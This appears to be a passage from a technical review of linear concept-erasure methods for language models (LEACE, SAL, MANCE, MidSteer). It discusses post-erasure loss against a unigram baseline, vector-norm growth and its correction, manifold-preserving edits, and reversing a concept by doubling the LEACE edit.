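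LEACE did more to Pythia 6.9B than remove part-of-speech information. The model's loss after erasure was 3.57, well above the 2.66 of a baseline that ignores context and uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part of speech could still use the topic and the preceding words, so it should do better than that baseline. To do worse, it has to give the correct tokens less probability than their overall frequency would suggest. Missing information doesn't require this, but it happens when later layers respond to unfamiliar vectors with confident wrong predictions, and a network with frozen weights can't learn to discount those vectors. The 160M and 12B models also did worse than the baseline.

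LEACE's edit is surgical compared with SAL's, and it makes the smallest average squared change at each layer, given the vectors that reach that layer. But it isn't surgical in the sense of removing only part-of-speech information from the network. The LLaMA results are more plausible because they stay below the baseline, but that alone doesn't prove the edit was clean. Neither does the random control, since it matches the number of dimensions but not the size of the change.

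The measured effect could also be too small. Each eraser guards only against linear classifiers, so a scrubbed network might still use nonlinear traces of part of speech within a layer. The increase of 1.04 bits in LLaMA 7B is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much the model relies on part of speech.

Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts, using behavioural measures that can show whether the network changes as expected. They also suggest applying scrubbing during training. The later layers could then adapt to the edited vectors, although the network might learn to encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

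### The growth of vector norms

In early scrubbing experiments, LEACE made the vectors at certain layers of some models grow until the computation produced invalid numbers. SAL never caused this, although it did more damage on average. Oblique projections such as LEACE can lengthen a vector, whereas orthogonal projections can't. In the earlier example with four points, LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁), which lengthens (1, 0) from 1 to 1.41 and shortens (1, 2) from 2.24 to 1.41.

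The average squared length of the four points falls from 3 to 2. LEACE can't increase this average on the fitting data, because it replaces each coordinate with its projection onto the variables uncorrelated with the concept, and a projection can't have more variance than the original. If vectors grow on average, the cause must be vectors unlike the fitting data or rounding errors, which whitening can magnify when some directions have very little variance.

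The correction compares the total variance before and after the edit. If P would increase it, Belrose and colleagues replace P with a mixture:

P′ = αP + (1 − α)P⊥

Here P⊥ is the orthogonal projection that removes the same directions, and α is between 0 and 1. Solving a quadratic equation gives the α that keeps the total variance equal to the original. The mixture still erases the concept, because PΣxz and P⊥Σxz are both zero. Its mean squared change is no larger than that of P⊥, but is no longer the smallest possible.

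They report that this stopped the divergence. An exactly computed LEACE map would never trigger the correction on the data it was fitted to, so rounding error probably caused at least part of the divergence.

### Keeping edited vectors close to natural ones

A vector of normal length can still be unlike those a network normally processes. In the example with four points, LEACE moves everything to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where none of the original points were. MANCE, the iterative eraser by Avitan and colleagues, is designed to avoid such vectors by moving each one only along directions in which nearby unedited vectors vary. After each step, it finds neighbours again around the new position, always among the unedited vectors. If it used edited vectors as neighbours, the edited vectors could all drift away from the unedited ones together.

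The researchers tested MANCE in 119 settings: the 39 combinations of language model and concept described earlier, plus 40 attributes of face photographs, each tested under two limits on damage to other attributes. Adding MANCE after INLP, LEACE or another existing eraser consistently reduced leakage. The researchers measured only how accurately probes could read the erased concept, and concepts that should survive, from the edited vectors. The results therefore support the claim that the edit leaves other concepts readable, but they don't show that the rest of the network would work normally on the edited vectors.

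MANCE's vectors at least fit back into the network, because they keep their original number of coordinates. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator, the kernel method they compare with MANCE, doesn't guarantee that this number stays the same.

*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, estimates a concept's effect as the difference between a model's predictions before and after LEACE. It does this only for disease detection, where a symptom can be absent. It treats erasure as ill-defined for concepts such as a person's gender or occupation, because its data always gives them some value.

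This caution is sensible, but it also applies to symptoms. LEACE moves the mean of each class to the overall mean, not to the mean of the patients without the symptom. If a third of the patients have a cough, both class means end up a third of the way from the original mean of the patients without a cough to the original mean of those with one.

For a concept with two values, exchanging them may be a clearer test than erasing them. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, derived the smallest affine edit that reverses the sign of the cross-covariance instead of setting it to zero. It is the LEACE formula with the subtracted part doubled:

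r(x) = x − 2W⁺QW(x − m)

For the four points, this edit swaps (1, 2) with (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with (−1, −2). Each point lands on an original point of the opposite class, so the later layers would receive only vectors that already occur in the data. The points match because the label is an exact linear function of them. In real data, the edit moves each vector by twice an imperfect estimate, and its mean squared change is four times that of LEACE.

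Gaintseva and colleagues also proved that a common way of suppressing a behaviour in generative models, subtracting a vector's component along the difference between two class means, is a special case of LEACE. This subtraction is the optimal eraser if the vectors have mean zero and are already whitened. If the edited layer ends in a matrix multiplication, an affine edit can become part of that layer's weights, so running the edited network takes no additional computation.
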